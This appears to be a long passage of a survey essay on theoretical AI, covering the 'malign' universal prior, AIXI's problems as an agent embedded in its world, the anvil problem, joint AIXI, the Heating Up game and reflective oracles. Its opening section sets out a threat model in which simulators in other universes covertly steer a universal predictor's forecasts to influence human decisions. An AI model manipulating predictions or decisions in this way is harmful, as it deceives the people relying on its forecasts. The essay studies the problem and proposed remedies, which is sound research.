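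Even simulators who can predict us need a reason to influence us. According to Wyeth, their universe must have simple laws, life that evolves fairly early (since late times may take many bits to specify), a great deal of computing power and inhabitants with a strong interest in other universes. The influence of civilisations with opposite aims might also cancel out. Xu replies that the simplest civilisation may have most of the weight, and that a hundred equally strong ones could each act with a probability of 1%, so that they seldom conflict. Simulators might also choose not to interfere. Those who rely on the universal prior themselves would suffer if everybody manipulated it, and nostalgebraist suggests that beings who expect others to reason as they do might all leave it alone.

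### A different machine, or a charge for time

All these lengths depend on the universal machine. According to Xu, this helps the simulators, because they can concentrate on predictors whose machine happens to give their universe a short program. He guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion predictors qualify. Ignoring the others makes $Z$ smaller and gains the simulators 20 to 30 bits, and considering only the one in a thousand decisions that matter gains them another ten.

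But the predictor's designers could also remove the 830-bit lead by choosing a machine with a short built-in instruction for finding their camera. They would then have to decide in advance which hypothesis to favour. Xu mentions a less partial remedy, letting very precise historical data determine the machine. Simulators would need many resources to reconstruct that history, and without it they couldn't tell which predictors favour them. This remedy fails if some universes can reconstruct the history with few resources, or if the simulators of different universes can coordinate.

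The speed prior addresses the problem more directly. It penalises a program by one bit each time its running time doubles, so a lead of 50 bits disappears once the simulators' program takes about $10^{15}$ times as long as the natural one. That isn't much for a program that has to wait for life to evolve and then simulate other universes. A lead of 830 bits would disappear only at a factor of about $10^{250}$. A strict time limit would exclude both programs, since, as a commenter on Wyeth's essay points out, our own universe would usually be too slow to count as a hypothesis. The predictor would then rely on quick approximations. Xu reports an argument by Evan Hubinger that even these may not be safe, because a fast program can search for another program that isn't especially fast, and requiring that second program to be fast might make the search take longer.

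### Influence without contact

If our observations come from an ordinary camera in an ordinary universe, no change to the simulators' world would affect any pixel we observe, so the simulators are irrelevant on the causal reading. Knowing their plans wouldn't improve anyone's forecast of the real recording either. Yet the universal predictor's forecast depends on those plans, so calculating it requires working out what the simulators want.

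A defender of the usual criterion can reply that each hypothesis has its own account of what causes the observations. In the simulators' program, the simulators straightforwardly produce them. The predictor doesn't know which program is correct, so it has to consider what affects the observations in each one.

This reply saves the criterion by expanding the relevant environment to include whatever affects the observations according to any hypothesis with substantial weight. The relevant environment then depends on the prior as well as on the world. Two predictors that share a camera but use different universal machines could therefore have different relevant environments, only one of which includes simulators. Since the simulators copy the data faithfully until they intervene, no earlier observation could show which predictor was right.

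The simulators may even change what the camera films. If people act on the forecast, and the forecast would have been different without the simulators' programs, then the simulators' plans affect later events. This influence comes through the predictor's own calculation, without any signal passing between the two worlds.

Wyeth once thought there was nothing wrong with this. If the best method of induction gives serious weight to simulators, perhaps everyone should. He partly changed his mind because the universal prior isn't conditioned on the fact that a reasoner is receiving the observations. They might come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so a natural hypothesis needs extra bits to pick out a place where somebody is thinking. A hypothesis about simulators who only care about decision-makers doesn't need those extra bits. A human reasoner already knows that a reasoner is asking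 the question, and so wouldn't give the simulators credit for explaining it. Wyeth compares the simulators' advantage to an argument for God: it is so unlikely that one would be a thinking being instead of a rock that another thinking being must have arranged it. He still finds no obvious logical flaw in Christiano's argument, but he guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

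In her review of Xu's essay, Kosoy thinks the danger extends well beyond Solomonoff induction. She expects it to affect any powerful agent that prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses directly in terms of its own observations, and can reason about which civilisations other universes contain. She proposes using hypotheses about the world that need no separate rule for locating the observer, which would remove the simulators' largest saving. Christiano agrees that this removes one of their advantages but doubts that it solves the problem.

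Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes his argument without the universal prior. He imagines an honest, superintelligent oracle that people ask whether to fight a neighbouring alien civilisation or accept its demands. By any normal calculation, war is the better choice. Then the oracle remembers Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation, and wonders whether it is in one itself. A universal predictor can't dismiss this thought as too speculative to act on, as a person could, because the choice of machine fixes the weight of every simulator's program before the first observation.

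## A computer joined to the world by two wires: whether the agent is part of its environment

A predictor that takes simulators into account must do its calculations somewhere, but the theory doesn't specify where. AIXI acts on its environment from outside, like a player pressing buttons and watching a screen, and no part of that environment does its computation. A real machine, however, would run on a computer that obeys the same physical laws as everything else the machine is trying to predict.

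Christiano works out a simple case in *AIXI and Existential Despair*. A program A, which approximates AIXI, runs on a computer in an indestructible box. One wire carries signals into the box and another carries them out. The universe starts in a simple state and follows simple laws, so a short program can describe all of it. Christiano asks what A would conclude about its own outputs.

### Three models of the output wire

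Suppose first that A can reason as well as exact Solomonoff induction. Two hypotheses fit its whole history. In the *control model* (Christiano's Model 1), A's outputs set the voltage on the output wire and physics governs everything else. In the *physics model* (his Model 2), A's outputs have no effect. The model simulates the universe, including the computer in the box, and the simulated computer puts the right voltages on the output wire. Both models read A's percepts off the input wire.

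Both models have predicted the same percepts so far, because the simulated computer does exactly what A does. They differ in what they predict for actions that A doesn't take. If A sent a 1 where the computer in fact sends a 0, a 1 would travel down the wire in the control model and a 0 in the physics model. AIXI chooses its actions by comparing such cases, so two models that predict the same percepts for the actions A takes can lead to very different behaviour.

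The control model is longer because it has to specify where and when A's outputs override the laws of physics. Christiano assumes that this takes 10,000 bits, a figure he considers optimistic. One commenter notes that both models already have to locate the input wire, after which locating the output wire should take few extra bits. Christiano agrees that this reduces the number of bits needed, but the program still needs instructions for setting a voltage at the right moments, and he thinks the difference in length remains large. With 10,000 extra bits, the odds in favour of the physics model are $2^{10{,}000}$, or about $10^{3010}$, to 1. The odds stay the same as long as the two models make the same predictions.

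The physics model simulates A along with everything else, so it leaves no A-shaped hole in the universe. Another commenter thinks it does leave one, and that it should therefore be the longer model. But the exception is in the control model, which has a wire whose voltage doesn't follow from the laws. Specifying that exception makes the program longer, as deleting the distant photon did.

The physics model can't tell A what to do, since it predicts the same rewards for every action. Write $R_q(a)$ for the reward that program $q$ returns after action $a$. The advantage of $a$ over another action $a'$ is

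$$\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\big(R_q(a)-R_q(a')\big)$$

Every program that ignores A's outputs adds zero to this sum, whatever its weight. A might therefore behave as if the control model were true, even though it gives that model almost no weight.

Christiano doubts this would happen, because many programs respond to A's outputs and are still much shorter than the control model. His deliberately silly example (Model 3) is a physics model with a password. A's outputs have no effect unless A sends the digits 0011011000111010100, which trigger a large reward. The digits and the instructions for giving the reward might take, say, 100 bits.

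| Model | What A's outputs do | Bits beyond the physics | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Nothing | 0 | Nothing |
| Password | One string of digits brings a reward | 100 | Send that string |
| Control | Set the voltage on the output wire | 10,000 | Act sensibly |

A gives the password model a probability of only about $10^{-30}$, but that is still about $10^{2980}$ times the probability of the control model, so A would send the password rather than do anything useful. When no reward comes, A drops this model and tries another password. There are 524,288 passwords of this length, and A could test them all in 524,306 steps by overlapping them. It would then still have passwords thousands of digits long to try, and the models for those also outweigh the control model.

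Christiano doesn't predict that A would spend its time in exactly this way, since many other strange models would influence it too. He concludes that A's behaviour would depend on arbitrary features of its prior.

### Exact AIXI and machines that approximate it

Wyeth points out in a comment on *AIXI and Existential Despair* that AIXI's prior takes actions as inputs, so a program doesn't have to explain them. He thinks Christiano's argument applies mainly when something can corrupt the actions, or when the prior has to predict them too.

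Free actions can offset the 10,000 bits that specify the connection to the wire, though they don't remove them directly. The physics model has to include the voltage on the output wire to predict what comes back on the input wire. If exact AIXI sets that voltage, no program can calculate its choices in general, since AIXI is incomputable. The physics model would have to list the choices it couldn't calculate, which adds one bit for each unpredictable yes-or-no choice. The control model receives the choices as input, so they add nothing to its length. After 10,000 such choices, the physics model is no longer the shorter of the two.

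The password model loses its lead in the same way, because it also ignores nearly everything AIXI sends. Adding a password to the control model instead would produce a model with only about $10^{-30}$ of the control model's weight, which would hardly affect AIXI's decisions. The reply therefore works for exact AIXI, provided that its choices are hard enough to predict. If AIXI always pressed the same button, the physics model would stay ahead.

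A computable approximation doesn't have this protection. The laws of physics determine everything Christiano's A does, so the physics model needs no extra bits to predict A's choices. If A's universe contained events that no program can predict, A could sometimes choose at random, and the physics model would then need one extra bit for each random choice.

How precisely the agent calculates also matters. Exact AIXI can ignore models in which its actions have no effect, because their contributions cancel exactly when it compares two actions. A machine that rounds its totals to 16 digits would lose a difference of one part in $10^{3010}$ and rate all actions equally. A machine that kept only its most probable model would have the same problem.

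Some commenters expect the strange models to cancel as well, because for each program that adds a reward after a password, another subtracts the same amount. Wyeth also regards cancellation as the natural expectation for an agent unsure whether its actions matter. But in Christiano's example, the remainder must be smaller than the control model's contribution, so the weights of the two password programs would have to match to about one part in $10^{2980}$. If "add" takes one bit less to write than "subtract" on the reference machine, the adding program has twice the weight of the other. Christiano calls perfect cancellation "outlandishly unlikely", and he seems to be right for an agent that uses the ideal weights. An approximation might avoid this problem because its search never considers passwords.

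Christiano sees another way an approximation might avoid the problem. A can't simulate a universe that contains A, so it can check only a few of the physics model's predictions for the output wire. It can check nearly all of the control model's predictions, which just say that the wire carries whatever A sent. If A treats each voltage it can't verify as a coin toss, the physics model loses one bit for each of them, and loses its lead after 10,000.

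He doesn't trust this protection, because it depends on A failing to understand something. People can't simulate their own brains either, but many believe that physics explains what they do. A sensible reasoner could give a fixed probability, say one per cent, to the hypothesis that physics predicts every voltage correctly. The physics model would then need about 7 extra bits in total, instead of one per voltage. A might also observe the signal in its own circuits that sets the output wire, and the control model would then explain little that the physics model leaves open.

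### One prior for actions and percepts

Wyeth (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports that he looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent, one that is a physical part of the world it predicts, and found none. (He had earlier offered rebuttals of nearly all criticisms of AIXI. He now calls that a drastic overstatement and considers many of the criticisms roughly correct but too informal.) In the paper that he announces there, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyse the most direct way of putting AIXI into its world. Their agent, *joint AIXI*, treats actions and percepts as one sequence,

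$$a_1e_1a_2e_2a_3e_3\dots$$

and uses the ordinary universal prior $M$ to predict all of it. A program now has to account for what the agent does as well as for what it perceives. To plan, the agent needs the probability of percepts given actions, which it obtains by multiplying the predictions at the percept positions:

$$J(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t}) := \prod_{i=1}^{t} M(e_i\mid a_1e_1\dots a_{i-1}e_{i-1}a_i)$$

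It then chooses actions by AIXI's usual rule, with $J$ in place of AIXI's own prior.

The change makes each action count as evidence about the world. Suppose that two programs have equal weight. One predicts rain and a 90% chance that the agent takes an umbrella. The other predicts dry weather and a 10% chance that the agent takes one. AIXI gives rain a probability of 50% whatever it does. When joint AIXI considers leaving the umbrella at home, the dry-weather program gains weight because it gave that choice a higher probability, and the probability of rain falls to 10%. Philosophers call this way of choosing *evidential decision theory*. It can make an agent leave its umbrella behind because doing so raises the probability of dry weather, even though the choice has no effect on the weather.

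Joint AIXI's actions don't come from any of the programs in its prior, because the agent is harder to compute than those programs. Wyeth and Hutter therefore treat the actions as though an opponent had picked them, and ask what the agent learns in the worst case.

It can fail to learn one of the simplest environments there is, in which the percept is a reward of 0 or 1 that merely echoes the action. This is the copied sequence again, with actions at the odd positions. Wyeth and Hutter take over the result of Lattimore and colleagues that the unnormalised predictor need not converge on the copies, and conclude that for some sequence of actions

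$$J(a_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})\to 0$$

The probability that joint AIXI assigns to every action so far being echoed goes to zero, even though every action has been echoed. Small doubts about each echo are enough to cause this if they keep recurring. By contrast, if a program of $k$ bits echoes the action, AIXI's own prior gives the complete series of echoes a weight of at least $2^{-k}$, however long the series gets.

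The failure occurs only if the agent takes peculiar actions, which joint AIXI might never do. In the echo environment, the best policy is to always choose 1. An agent that did so would produce a history of only 1s, which is computable, so Solomonoff's original error bound would apply. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

Normalising the predictions restores learning in every deterministic environment whose percepts never stop. A computable rule determines each percept in such an environment, so the theorem on selected bits applies, and the probability of the correct percept tends to 1 whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely that this extends to stochastic environments, such as one that echoes the action nine times out of ten, but they leave the question open. They would also like a proof that the agent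 learns quickly when it chooses its own actions.

They mention a variant in which each program first predicts the percepts, and the agent then averages these predictions. A program's weight in this average depends on how well it has predicted percepts, so mispredicting actions doesn't lower it. The resulting prior is never worse than AIXI's by more than a constant factor, so an agent using it learns the echo. The prior still includes programs that connect actions and percepts through a common cause, such as the weather in the umbrella example.

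### Results from November 2026

Bauwens and Kuznetsov's theorem on copied bits implies that predicting one's own actions can make the total error infinite in the echo environment, even for the normalised joint predictor. The total grows slowly, at most roughly as the square of the logarithm of the number of actions. If the predictor takes the actions as inputs instead, as in AIXI's prior, the total stays finite.

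Their result about the sunrise also applies to joint AIXI. For some incomputable sequences of actions, joint AIXI would assign zero probability to a button working forever, even if it had worked every time so far. Joint AIXI is itself incomputable, so it might take such actions.

Reflective oracles, which let programs query one another's behaviour, help more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats joint AIXI mainly as an example of what goes wrong, and builds its own joint prior with such an oracle. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves that a universal predictor of this kind learns every computable rule for selected bits, including probabilistic ones.

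The proof makes the actions free again. Take a hypothesis that follows the true rule for the percepts and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the actions. The predictor and this hypothesis do equally well on the actions, so those terms cancel when one compares them. The hypothesis can gain on the predictor only at the percepts, and its description length limits the total gain. If a program of $k$ bits computes the rule, the expected sum of squared errors is therefore at most

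$$\tfrac12\,k\ln 2+\text{constant}$$

which is about 7 plus a constant for a rule of 20 bits. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can't use this argument, because its forecasts are incomputable and no program in its prior can copy them. Kusum notes that the question about rules with probabilities remains open for the ordinary predictor.

Randomness in the environment no longer prevents an agent with a reflective oracle from learning. For agents without such an oracle, the new results mostly show how hard it can be to predict one's own actions. All of these theorems are about the percepts that follow the actions the agent actually takes. Christiano's control model and physics model agree about those percepts, so the theorems can't show which model should guide A's choices.

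A joint prior handles the two wires differently. It gives the physics model full credit for predicting what the computer will do. When the agent considers some other action, the physics model no longer contributes to the forecast, because it predicted that this action wouldn't happen. The forecast then comes from programs in which the computer does take the action, perhaps because a stray particle has flipped a bit. In such a world the altered signal travels down the wire and has its normal effects, so the agent might still choose sensibly. But programs in which the unusual action coincides with some other unusual event would also keep their weight, and nobody has shown that the programs with normal effects outweigh them.

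### The anvil

A machine that treats itself as outside its environment might also destroy itself by accident. Yudkowsky calls this the *anvil problem*, in which the machine drops an anvil on its own computer to see what happens.

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AIXI could never understand the danger. In each of its hypotheses, a program prints something and AIXI perceives it. AIXI can predict what it will see after the anvil falls, but it has no hypothesis in which the crushed computer is the one that made the prediction. Bensinger calls such an agent *Cartesian*, after Descartes's separation of mind and matter. He wants to replace Solomonoff induction with a method that includes *bridge hypotheses*, which link the states of a physical machine to its experiences and thoughts.

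Bensinger considers whether more information about the hardware would help. Exact AIXI is incomputable, so no program in its prior can describe a machine that runs it. AIXItl, Hutter's computable version, examines programs of up to $l$ bits that run for up to $t$ steps per cycle. (It is far too slow to build, since with $l=1{,}000$ it would need more than $10^{300}$ steps per cycle.) AIXItl could learn much about the computer attached to its camera from a mirror, its shadow or a filing cabinet full of its own plans. But it is longer than $l$ bits, so it can't include a complete copy of itself among its hypotheses. Bensinger argues that even if it understood all the physics of its hardware, it would still expect to go on thinking after the hardware was gone.

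He also argues that adding programs that stop wouldn't help. An instruction to stop takes extra bits, and since the percepts have never stopped so far, they provide no evidence to offset the extra length.

This part of the argument is weaker. The universal prior already contains programs that stop printing, and AIXI can treat the end of its percepts as zero reward from then on. A program may not need extra bits to stop. If it simulates the world, it must find the input wire before it can print the next percept. Once an anvil has crushed the wire, one program might search for it forever and print nothing, while another might print whatever voltage it finds in the same place. Which is shorter depends on how they locate the wire, so the prior might give the end of all percepts a high probability or a tiny one. Bensinger's broader point still holds, since even the program that stops printing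 doesn't specify where AIXI's thinking takes place.

Hutter disagrees, according to Wyeth, who discussed the problem with him. Hutter has always insisted that AIXI wouldn't drop the anvil, because humans long believed in an immaterial soul and mostly got along fine. Critics reply that humans had pain to protect them. People who can't feel pain sometimes blind themselves, or walk on an injured foot until they lose the leg. Wyeth answers that designers can give a machine a substitute for pain by lowering its reward whenever sensors detect a threat to its body. The machine can learn to avoid these signals before it knows what they mean, without being told what its body is.

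### When the arm doesn't obey

Wyeth and Hutter eventually noticed that they had been using different definitions of AIXI. The standard rule specifies what AIXI does after a history it could have produced, but not what it should do if the history contains actions it would not have chosen. This could happen, for example, if someone put electrodes into its computer.

The obvious extension is to keep the record of the actions actually taken and continue as well as possible from there. Wyeth compares this version of AIXI to someone who takes over the controller after watching a clumsy friend play a video game. The friend's bad moves reveal nothing about the rules of the game. Similarly, AIXI learns nothing about its own hardware from the electrodes, because its record just contains some poor actions.

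Wyeth proposes that AIXI should instead ignore the recorded actions and work out what it would have chosen at each step, given its percepts:

$$a^*_t=\pi(a^*_1e_1\dots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi$ is AIXI's rule for choosing actions. AIXI still observes what its body actually did through its percepts, for instance when a camera films its arm. If it chose to move the arm left but sees it move right, it has to explain the mismatch.

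Suppose engineers reverse the arm's movement 20 times in 1,000 steps, each time by switching on a current that the camera can see. A program that lists the reversals as exceptions needs about 138 extra bits, because there are more than $10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 steps out of 1,000. A program can instead contain the rule "the current reverses the arm", which takes the same number of bits however often it applies. As the experiments continue, AIXI comes to favour programs that explain the interference by the physics of its computer. These programs also imply that a crushed computer would never again move the arm as AIXI chose, which might mean no reward from then on, so AIXI would have a good reason to leave the anvil alone.

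Let $f$ be a computable rule for how the interference changes actions, and let $\mu$ be the environment. Wyeth proves that an AIXI whose actions are altered by $f$ receives any given series of percepts in $\mu$ with exactly the same probability as an undisturbed AIXI in a larger environment that contains both $\mu$ and $f$. AIXI therefore deals with the interference as it does with any other fact about the world.

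On the causal reading, the computer is part of the relevant environment because damaging it would change what arrives on the input wire. On the predictive reading, its relevance depends on what the agent records. If the agent records the signals that left the computer, the computer's state doesn't help predict their effects outside it. If the agent records the actions it meant to take, the computer's state helps predict whether the arm will carry them out.

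Wyeth thinks the modified AIXI wouldn't adopt Christiano's physics model and conclude that its choices do nothing. The physics of its computer is very hard to predict, whereas by assumption the agent calculates its own choices with certainty. The hypothesis that its choices control the arm therefore makes better predictions whenever the machine works properly. As Wyeth puts it, the agent believes it has free will exactly when it does. His argument depends on the same incomputability that protected exact AIXI from the physics model, which a real machine would only approximate.

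A real machine would also recalculate its past choices imperfectly. If it later gained computing power, it might regard its earlier mistakes as interference and conclude that more computing power prevents it. Wyeth hasn't been able to prove whether this would happen. One commenter suggests that such a machine could estimate the effects of losing computing power fairly well, but not what a much smarter version of itself would achieve.

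The proposal also relies on engineers to tamper harmlessly with the machine before they give it a strong arm and an anvil. The machine learns about its hardware from how the tampering affects its actions. Wyeth suspects that it couldn't reach the same conclusion merely by noticing that the world contains computers, but he isn't certain and can't think of a case where this limitation would be a defect in practice.

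## An agent that can overheat: effects that bypass the observations

The electrodes in AIXI's computer changed how its arm moved, and its camera could film the result. But a computer also affects its surroundings just by running, because every calculation takes time and gives off heat. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a game in which this heat decides the outcome.

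### The Heating Up game

An agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but the agent must first reverse a *hash*, a scrambled code that is easy to compute from the original secret but very hard to undo. The box also contains a thermometer. If the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys all the prizes, and the agent gets nothing whichever action it takes.

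Soares gives no figures for the heat. Suppose the secret has 30 bits, which allows about 1.07 billion possibilities, and the only way to find it is to try them one by one. Suppose also that the thermometer can withstand a million tries.

| Program | Action | Tries | Prizes, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the single prize at once | P | none | 1 |
| Searches until it finds the secret | X | 537 million on average | 0.009 |
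| Has the secret stored in advance | X | none | 10 |
| Searches for up to a million tries, then settles for one prize | nearly always P | at most a million | 1.008 |

The percept that an environment returns can depend only on the history and the latest action. The program that searches to the end and the program with the stored secret both output X, so any environment must respond to both in the same way. Yet one nearly always gets nothing and the other gets ten prizes. Making the environment probabilistic doesn't help, because the chance of ten prizes after X would still have to be the same for both. The search takes longer, but the theory doesn't record how long an action takes to compute, and nothing happens in the environment until the action arrives.

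Counting heat as part of the action, so that the agent outputs "X, hot" or "X, cool", would not fully repair the definition. A rule could then give the right number of prizes for each action, but AIXI picks the best action, "X, cool", which it may be unable to produce. Whether it can depends on its program and hardware, which the definition was supposed to leave out.

For a single deterministic agent, we can always write a rule that returns whatever that agent actually receives. If the agent takes the single prize, the rule must return 1 after P and may return anything after X. Such a rule can't compare agents. It also doesn't settle what this agent would have received for X, which depends on whether it would have had the secret stored or would have searched. Soares points out that nobody has a good account of what it means to ask what would happen if a deterministic agent did something it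 doesn't do.

AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, would probably get nothing, because it needs so many steps per cycle that it would overheat before deciding to take the single prize.

### Changes to the predictor itself

Read causally, the usual criterion correctly includes the agent's heat in the relevant environment, because the heat changes the number of prizes the agent receives. Only the formal definition fails in this game, because the heat affects the percepts without passing through the actions.

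The criterion works less well when the world changes the predictor instead of its observations. Suppose a predictor of the even process stores the machine's state as one bit, and a stray particle flips this bit while the machine is in state A. The flip doesn't change the symbols, because the predictor has no influence on the machine. But the predictor is now certain that the next symbol will be 1, when the correct probability is one half. If the next symbol is 0, the predictor will have given it zero probability.

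Removing the particle would change no observation, so the particle is irrelevant on the causal reading. Knowing about it would still help, because a predictor that expected such flips could keep three copies of the bit and use the majority value. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only about three times in a million. This problem does not arise in the theory of causal states, which assumes a perfect record of the past.

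The world can also affect the predictor's speed or survival. A hot room might slow its computer so much that the forecast for noon isn't ready until one o'clock. A power cut might end the forecasts while the camera, on its own battery, keeps recording. The universal prior can represent the end of the observations, but it cannot represent observations that continue after the predictor has stopped. A predictor that runs on a real machine therefore has reason to model anything that affects its forecasts, including things that don't affect the observations.

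### A predictor too small for its own world

Such a predictor might try to include its own computer in its model of the world. Soares explains why this is difficult for one that, like AIXItl, considers only programs shorter than $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per turn. With $l=20$ and $t=1{,}000$, there are about a million programs to run, which can take a billion steps per turn. A program that simulates a world containing this predictor has to carry out those billion steps too. That is a million times the limit, so the predictor excludes the program and gives zero probability to any world that contains the predictor itself.

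Raising the time limit $t$ doesn't help. If $t$ rises to 10,000, the predictor itself may need ten billion steps, so a hypothesis that simulates the world containing it would still exceed the limit by a factor of a million. Exact Solomonoff induction avoids the problem only because it requires more computation than any world it considers.

Memory sets a similar limit. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats an agent as a small machine that its environment simulates, and shows that the number of the agent's internal states limits its capacity. An agent with $n$ bits of memory has $2^n$ states. If its world consists of those bits and ten more, the world has $2^{n+10}$ states, an average of 1,024 for each state of the agent, so the agent can't distinguish them all.

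A predictor can forecast well even if it gives zero probability to its own existence. It only needs a program that reproduces its observations, and that program can be much simpler than the world. For example, a computer that predicts the even process is in the same universe as the process, but a two-state model that leaves out the computer gives the best possible forecasts.

The size problem matters when the observations depend on the predictor's own calculations. Sometimes a rough summary of these calculations is enough. In the Heating Up game, the agent needs to know that it can safely make a million tries, but it doesn't need to know how each try will turn out. But a summary wouldn't help if a screen always showed the opposite of the predictor's best guess. To predict the screen, a program would have to work out the guess, and the predictor doesn't have time to run such a program.

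Soares concludes that an agent inside its world must be able to reason about worlds it can't compute. To do this, the agent must assign probabilities to the results of calculations it hasn't finished, such as one in ten for each possible value of a distant digit of $\pi$. He saw no satisfactory theory of this *logical uncertainty* in 2015.

### Three open questions

Solomonoff's problem specifies a set of possible worlds, a way to score predictions and a weight for each world. Soares calls the corresponding problem for a predictor inside its world *naturalised induction*, and argues that none of these three parts is clear there.

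Most programs don't contain the predictor, so it would be strange to count them all as worlds to test it against. But "contain" is hard to define. One program might run the predictor's code step by step, while another looks up the same outputs in a long table, and it isn't obvious that the second program contains the predictor. The set of worlds must also include the real one. Current physics seems computable to any desired precision, but physics once looked Newtonian, and Soares doesn't want the definition to depend on today's theories being right.

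It is also unclear how to score a predictor inside the world, because it can influence what it has to predict. If it puts tape over its camera, it can predict darkness perfectly from then on. The scoring rule would have to settle whether that counts as success, and whether the predictor gets credit for building a better camera. The world might also rewrite the predictor halfway through the test, and then it is unclear whose predictions to score.

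The weights should favour simple worlds, but a "possible reality" may not be a program whose length one can measure. Soares expects that a good answer would also show how a reasoner's own existence should affect its beliefs. Wyeth's doubts about the simulators depended on this question.

### Letting the world run the agent

Three years before Soares's paper, Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* proposed a definition of the best agent for a world that contains it. The paper starts from Stuart Russell's *bounded optimality*, in which a program runs on a given computer for a fixed time at each step, and the agent takes a default action if the program hasn't finished. This accounts for limited time, but the computer is still outside the world.

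Orseau and Ring first move the agent's code and memory into the world. At each step the agent proposes its next version, and the world determines which version runs. No agent can then do as well as every other agent in all worlds, because rewards can depend on the agent's code. For any agent, there is a world that always gives it a reward of 0 and every other agent 1. At this stage a machine outside the world still runs the code and has unlimited time.

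They then let the world run the code too. The agent becomes a part of the world's state, $\pi_t$, that changes from step to step, and there are no separate actions or observations. The best agent is

$$\pi^*:=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{l}}V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{1:t-1}):=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{1:t-1})\Big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\Big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability that the world turns the agent into $\pi_t$, $u$ is the value of the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the importance of step $t$. The programmers choose only the first program, $\pi_1$. The set $\Pi^l$ contains programs of up to $l$ bits, because without a limit the best first program might be infinitely long. After the first step, the world determines how long the agent is and how much computing it gets.

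One example is set in the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its "heart". The value is 1 at every step while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns from outside may destroy the heart, so the best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average. That square may need sophisticated defences, but it doesn't have to contain a description of its goal.

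This definition gives a clear answer for the Heating Up game. If $\rho$ describes a box whose secret the programmers know, the program with the stored secret is the best of the four. If all secrets are equally likely, the best is the program that searches for up to a million tries and then takes the single prize. The definition compares different programs, so it doesn't require working out what a deterministic agent would have received for another action.

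Orseau and Ring handle self-reference in the same way. They define the value of each program within the limits its world imposes and select the program with the highest value, which need not contain a model of itself.

However, the definition is hard to use because it depends almost entirely on $\rho$. Programmers would need to know how the world treats every program they could write. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into" $\rho$. Soares objects that the definition assumes the beliefs that a theory of naturalised induction should provide. Wyeth and Hutter agree that it seems to capture all the problems of being part of the world, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) also concludes that the definition can't be the basis of a solution.

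This objection seems right about the design of agents. The definition still specifies what a good design would have to achieve, and we can use it to rank programs in a world as simple as the one in the table. But we can prove almost nothing from it about what the best agent must represent.

### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

Another approach keeps actions and percepts separate and tries to include the agent in its own hypotheses. Because AIXI is incomputable, none of the worlds it considers contains an exact copy of it. Adding a world with such a copy doesn't solve the problem, because the addition changes AIXI's predictions and therefore its choices, so the copy may no longer match AIXI.

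Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around this in 2015, when they introduced reflective oracles, which answer questions of the form "Is the probability that program $T$ outputs 1 greater than $p$?", where $T$ may itself consult the oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.9, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the true probability were above 0.9, the oracle would answer yes, and the program would always output 0. If it were below 0.9, the oracle would answer no, and the program would always output 1. Either case is a contradiction, so the probability must be exactly 0.9. The oracle may answer at random when the probability equals $p$, and here it must answer yes 10% of the time.

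A program can find any such probability to any precision by asking the oracle about different values of $p$. Ten questions narrow it to a range of width 1/1,024. If a program sometimes runs forever without giving an answer, the oracle divides the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1 in some consistent way.

A version of AIXI with access to this oracle can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. This solves the *grain of truth* problem in game theory, the problem of how players can all give some probability to the strategies the others actually use. When players repeat a known game forever, their play approaches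 an equilibrium in which no player could gain much by changing strategy alone. In unknown games, the result holds for players who explore more by picking a hypothesis at random according to its weight and following the best plan for that hypothesis for a while.

Some reflective oracles are also *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce better and better approximations to their answers but can't tell how close it is. Wyeth and Hutter consider the oracle version of AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly for this reason. But they consider it a serious limitation that the agent still has unlimited computing power.

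Because of this limitation, the approach doesn't help with the Heating Up game. The oracle's answers take no time and produce no heat. The worlds the agent considers are still rules that map actions to percepts, so two agents that output X still receive the same prizes. The oracle avoids the size problem by giving the agent and its world the same unlimited help, which a computer in a box doesn't have.

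### Predicting one's own choices

Hutter, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed *Self-AIXI* in 2023. AIXI plans all its future actions, whereas Self-AIXI predicts them. It has one mixture of hypotheses about the world, $\xi$, and another about its own way of choosing, $\zeta$. At each step it takes the action

$$a_t:=\arg\max_{a}\,Q_{\xi,\zeta}(h,a)$$

where $Q_{\xi,\zeta}(h,a)$ is the reward it expects after the history $h$ if it does $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. As it learns that it always makes this one-step improvement, its predictions begin to include later improvements, so in effect it looks two steps ahead, then three, and so on. Wyeth and colleagues think this arguably describes human planning too, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

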